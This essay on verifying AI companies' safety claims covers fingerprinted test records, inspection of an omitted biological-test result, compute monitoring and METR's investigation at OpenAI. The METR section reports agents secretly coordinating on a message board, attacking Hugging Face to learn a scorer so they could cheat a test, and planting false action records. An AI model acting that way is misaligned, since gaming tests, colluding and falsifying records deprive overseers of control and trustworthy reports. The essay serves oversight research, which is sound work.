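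Suppose that on September 14 the company computes the fingerprint of the file containing its biological result and sends the fingerprint to the receiving office. The office records the date but learns nothing about the score. If an inspector computes the file's fingerprint again in November and it matches, the file has not changed since the deposit. Robert Hooke used the same idea in 1676, when he published his law of springs as an anagram. Two years later he published the solution, a Latin sentence, which proved that he had known the law in 1676.

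The method fails for a document short enough to guess. If a record contains only the words "biological test score" and a whole-number percentage, there are just 101 possible records. Anyone who has the fingerprint can compute the fingerprints of all 101 and see which one matches. To prevent this, the company can add random text to the document before computing the fingerprint. With 128 random bits, someone making a trillion guesses a second would need about ten billion billion years to try every possibility. The company has to keep the random text with the record, because nobody can verify the fingerprint without it.

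A matching fingerprint shows only that the record is unchanged, not that it is true. Someone could also deposit two fingerprints, one for a record of a pass and one for a record of a failure, and later reveal whichever record was convenient. The office should therefore number the deposits and be able to demand the file behind each one.

Numbered deposits would also expose some omissions. If the law required a fingerprint for every dangerous-capability test, a company that ran ten tests would have to make ten deposits. If its report then described only nine results, the office could ask about the tenth without having read any of the records. The company could skip the tenth deposit, but the people who ran the test would know that it had broken a clear rule, and the violation would be simple to report.

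An employee can use the method without copying company files. The employee adds random text to their own dated notes and sends the office a fingerprint of the result. They can later prove that the notes existed before any dispute over a dismissal.

### Checking the omitted result

In the invented case, the attorney general chooses a reading room at the company, because moving the model would add risk without helping to answer the main question. In California, the attorney general can issue subpoenas in an investigation, so the arrangement doesn't require the company's consent.

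The office first orders the company to preserve its records of every dangerous-capability test of the past year, all drafts of the report to the government, the access logs and the tested versions of the model. The order covers far more than the office needs, which makes it harder for managers to guess what the warning said. The company has one day to send a fingerprint of each file. It could still alter a file before computing the fingerprint, so the inspector later compares the files with backups and with logs that managers can't edit.

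A week later an inspector and a biologist hired by the office arrive at the company. Three records would be enough to confirm the omission, but the company argues that the September test was faulty, so the visitors also rerun it. Engineers load the model, and the inspector checks its fingerprint against the one in the September test log. The biologist checks that the refusals are off and the questions are the original ones. The answers stay on the company's machine, where the biologist reads a sample to judge whether the scoring is sensible.

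The new score probably won't be exactly 62 percent, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If the test has 1,000 questions and chance affects each answer independently, two runs of the same model should usually differ by no more than about 4 points. A score of 60 would therefore support the September result, while a score of 40 would suggest that somebody had changed the model, the settings or the scoring, and the inspector would have to find out which. Using 100 randomly chosen questions would produce fewer hazardous answers, but the margin of error would rise to nearly 10 points, which is barely small enough to distinguish a score of 62 from the threshold of 50.

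The inspector then compares the October 2 draft with the October 9 final report. The report's description of its scope confirms that it was meant to cover biological tests.

Finally, the office releases the one-sentence public version of the warning as its own finding. The company sees the sentence two days earlier but can't veto it. No weights, questions or answers have left the building. The finding doesn't cover why the result disappeared, which the office would have to establish through interviews and messages.

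### Overseen computers and interviews of equal length

Countries that signed an agreement on AI would face a similar problem, with more at stake and less trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how each country could check that the others were following the rules without taking their models, data or code. It draws on 18 expert interviews and focuses on projects that use thousands of AI chips for months.

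They say inspectors have to verify both that the computing a country declares follows the rules and that the country isn't doing any large-scale computing it hasn't declared. They propose six largely separate layers of checks, so that one can catch what another misses. One layer uses security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices outside the chips, and three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

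When its computers are overseen, the country keeps its models and declares what its data centres have run. Devices that both sides have inspected record the data passing between chips, or physical signs such as the chips' power use. A small "trusted cluster" of computers that both sides can physically secure repeats parts of the declared work and checks that the results match. If the data centre drew more power than the declared work can explain, it has probably run something else.

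Baker and colleagues consider most of this unfinished. They expect that cheaters could get around the hardware layers until research and infrastructure advance substantially. They also warn that verification could expose secrets or concentrate power, and they want more than one party to approve any enforcement built into the hardware.

Monitoring the computers would probably miss the omitted biological result even if it worked perfectly. Suppose the test used eight chips for one hour in a data centre with 10,000 chips. That is 8 of the 240,000 chip-hours available in a day, or one part in 30,000, which is too little for any realistic power measurement to detect. Monitoring can detect a secret training run, but a secret test is too small, so finding one depends on people.

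The layers that rely on people need the least preparation. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but say it is unclear how well they work, because that depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. The whistleblowing they describe would be narrow in scope and not public, much like a report to a receiving office.

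The equal-length interviews that the paper proposes protect people who speak. An inspector sees many employees one at a time and gives each the same amount of time, whether or not they have anything to say. Otherwise, a person with a serious concern would stand out by staying two hours when everyone else stayed ten minutes. If the inspector in the invented case interviewed 20 employees for 30 minutes each, the interviews would take 10 hours, and the company would have at most a 1 in 20 chance of identifying the one who spoke.

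The protection is weaker if the inspector then acts on something only a few people knew. Only five employees had seen both the result and the report, so managers could narrow the source to those five however many people the inspector interviewed. The inspector should include all five in the interviews and wait before following up. Regular interviews would help too, because then managers couldn't infer from the inspector's visit that somebody had complained.

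### METR's six days at OpenAI

The most detailed public example of outside access to an AI company's internal records is the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they could see and what OpenAI ruled out.

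On July 29 the two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh question, which was whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The official period was 18 days, but nearly all the data came from the week that began on July 7.

| Access | What OpenAI allowed | Limit |
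|---|---|---|
| **Time** | Six days on site over three visits | The original plan was two days |
| **Agents' records** | About 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning | No direct access to OpenAI's systems; the investigators had to request data |
| **Agents' messages** | More than 70,000 messages and files from one message board | A small share of the agents' communication took place elsewhere |
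| **Staff** | In-depth conversations with nine researchers | The investigators had to request them |
| **Models** | Free use of GPT-5.6 Sol for analysis | No access to the main model in the incident |
| **Publication** | The investigators could describe the scope and terms in general | OpenAI could redact anything else that wasn't public |

OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant the investigators could read what the model had done but couldn't test what it would do in other circumstances.

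The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could cheat on a test with many impossible tasks. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, the agents had planted false records of actions, though METR saw only small experiments of this kind. An inspector can't assume that a computer record is accurate just because no employee has altered it.

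The investigators got more complete evidence because OpenAI was willing to extend their access. During the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They noted in a draft that the set was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set. It had chosen these by a simpler rule, selecting transcripts in which the agent had used the main message board. METR substantially revised its report and checked that the data now covered the vast majority of the relevant activity.

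The reading room also had to contain a lot of computing power because the incident was too large to investigate on paper. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours for each million. The investigators therefore gave much of the reading to AI agents, used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing credits, and had OpenAI raise their usage limit tenfold. METR cautioned that these agents were often unreliable. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the agents were mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity under investigation.

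METR took no payment apart from the credits. Its private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the models' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version to protect its intellectual property. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. It stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to the conclusions.

The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had penetrated its systems, and how good its own investigation and planned repairs were. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* accurately describes the work as a third-party assessment of the models' behaviour that informed the company's analysis, but the investigators didn't see the report before publication or check its claims. Senator Blumenthal, citing the *New York Times*, complained that OpenAI had dictated the terms, and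 asked whether it had refused any of the investigators' requests.

Those exclusions would matter a great deal in the invented case. The investigators could establish what the agents did because OpenAI also wanted to know. The employee's warning is about what managers did, and a company is much less likely to ask evaluators to examine that. An official with a subpoena is therefore a better choice for checking such a warning than an invited evaluator.

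### From invitations to permanent access

OpenAI's arrangement covered one incident, but METR had broader access for its Frontier Risk Report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and review non-public evidence. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then had a say in which non-public evidence METR could use.

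On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House accord. Duball gives its formal name as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies promised internal controls, an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to review the auditors' findings, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, though it allows that Congress might later write the steps into law.

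The commitments were given deadlines in December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each company is to hire its auditor and form an internal safety-monitoring team by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for its controls by January 31, 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor would find the omitted biological result only if the job included comparing test records with what the company told the government. A control that requires two signatures on every report could work as designed even if both people signed a misleading report.

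In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), committed the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to giving a team of outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, describes this as permanent access to Anthropic's safety practices.

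In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation with five principles: embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and auditing, and two kinds of limit on the pace of development. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the first as embedded evaluators with "employee-like access", so the law would require every leading company to do roughly what Anthropic now does by choice.

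An embedded evaluator, like the government evaluators in the SAFE AI Act, might notice the omitted result before anyone had to blow the whistle. Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they haven't told senior management, but warn that some employees will censor themselves. Since American law doesn't clearly protect these conversations, a company that welcomes evaluators should promise in writing that employees may answer the evaluators' questions.

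### Theft, selection and dependence on goodwill

Outside access creates new opportunities for thieves. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That count includes all kinds of outside firms, not just reviewers, but a reviewer who stores notes carelessly poses the same sort of risk. Reviews can also improve security by finding weaknesses that the company has missed.

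The objection is strongest against the regulator's facility, because it is the only design that creates another complete copy of the weights outside the company. Suppose a company has a 2 percent chance each year of losing its weights to a thief, and the facility is no safer. Keeping a copy there all year would nearly double the risk, but keeping it for one week and then destroying the drives would add only about 0.04 percentage points. A facility that held six companies' models permanently would be an attractive target for thieves, so it should hold a model only while officials are testing it. The reading room adds no copy of the weights, but its inspectors can still learn algorithmic secrets and remember them after they leave.

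A company that decides what to show can also mislead an honest inspector. Amodei admits that Anthropic's own safety reports have this problem: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). METR's experience at OpenAI shows that a better rule for choosing data can help. An inspector can ask for everything that matches a simple description, or pick records at random from a complete list.

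Random checks can easily miss a single omission, however. An inspector who examines three of ten test results at random has a 30 percent chance of picking the one missing from the report. If an employee names that test, the inspector is certain to find it. Secure inspection and whistleblowing therefore work better together, because the employee can point to evidence the inspector may not know exists, and the inspector can verify what the employee may not be able to prove safely.

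Evaluators also depend on the companies they evaluate. METR acknowledged that its work relies on "strong working relationships with companies", and that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These considerations affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the Hugging Face report, although METR stands by its conclusions. An evaluator in that position may choose a milder word or not press for another question, even if everything it publishes is true. Readers can't measure the effect because they don't see the sentences METR rejected.

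A legal right of access would reduce this dependence, and Blumenthal wants Congress to make independent audits mandatory. The same law could require companies to pay into a common fund, so that no company could punish an evaluator by withdrawing money or computing credits. It could also give evaluators the final decision on wording, with an official to settle disputes over trade secrets.

Amodei's precedent, the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, suggests that a legal right isn't enough. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York placed an examiner, Carmen Segarra, at Goldman Sachs and dismissed her in 2012. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and she said her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about Goldman's conflict-of-interest policy. The Reserve Bank denied that this was why it dismissed her, and a court threw out her lawsuit. But in 2009 an internal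 review at the Reserve Bank had found its staff too deferential to the banks they supervised. Goldman couldn't have locked Segarra out, and the pressure she described came from her own employer. Evaluators inside AI companies would need a protected way to report their own managers as well as the company.
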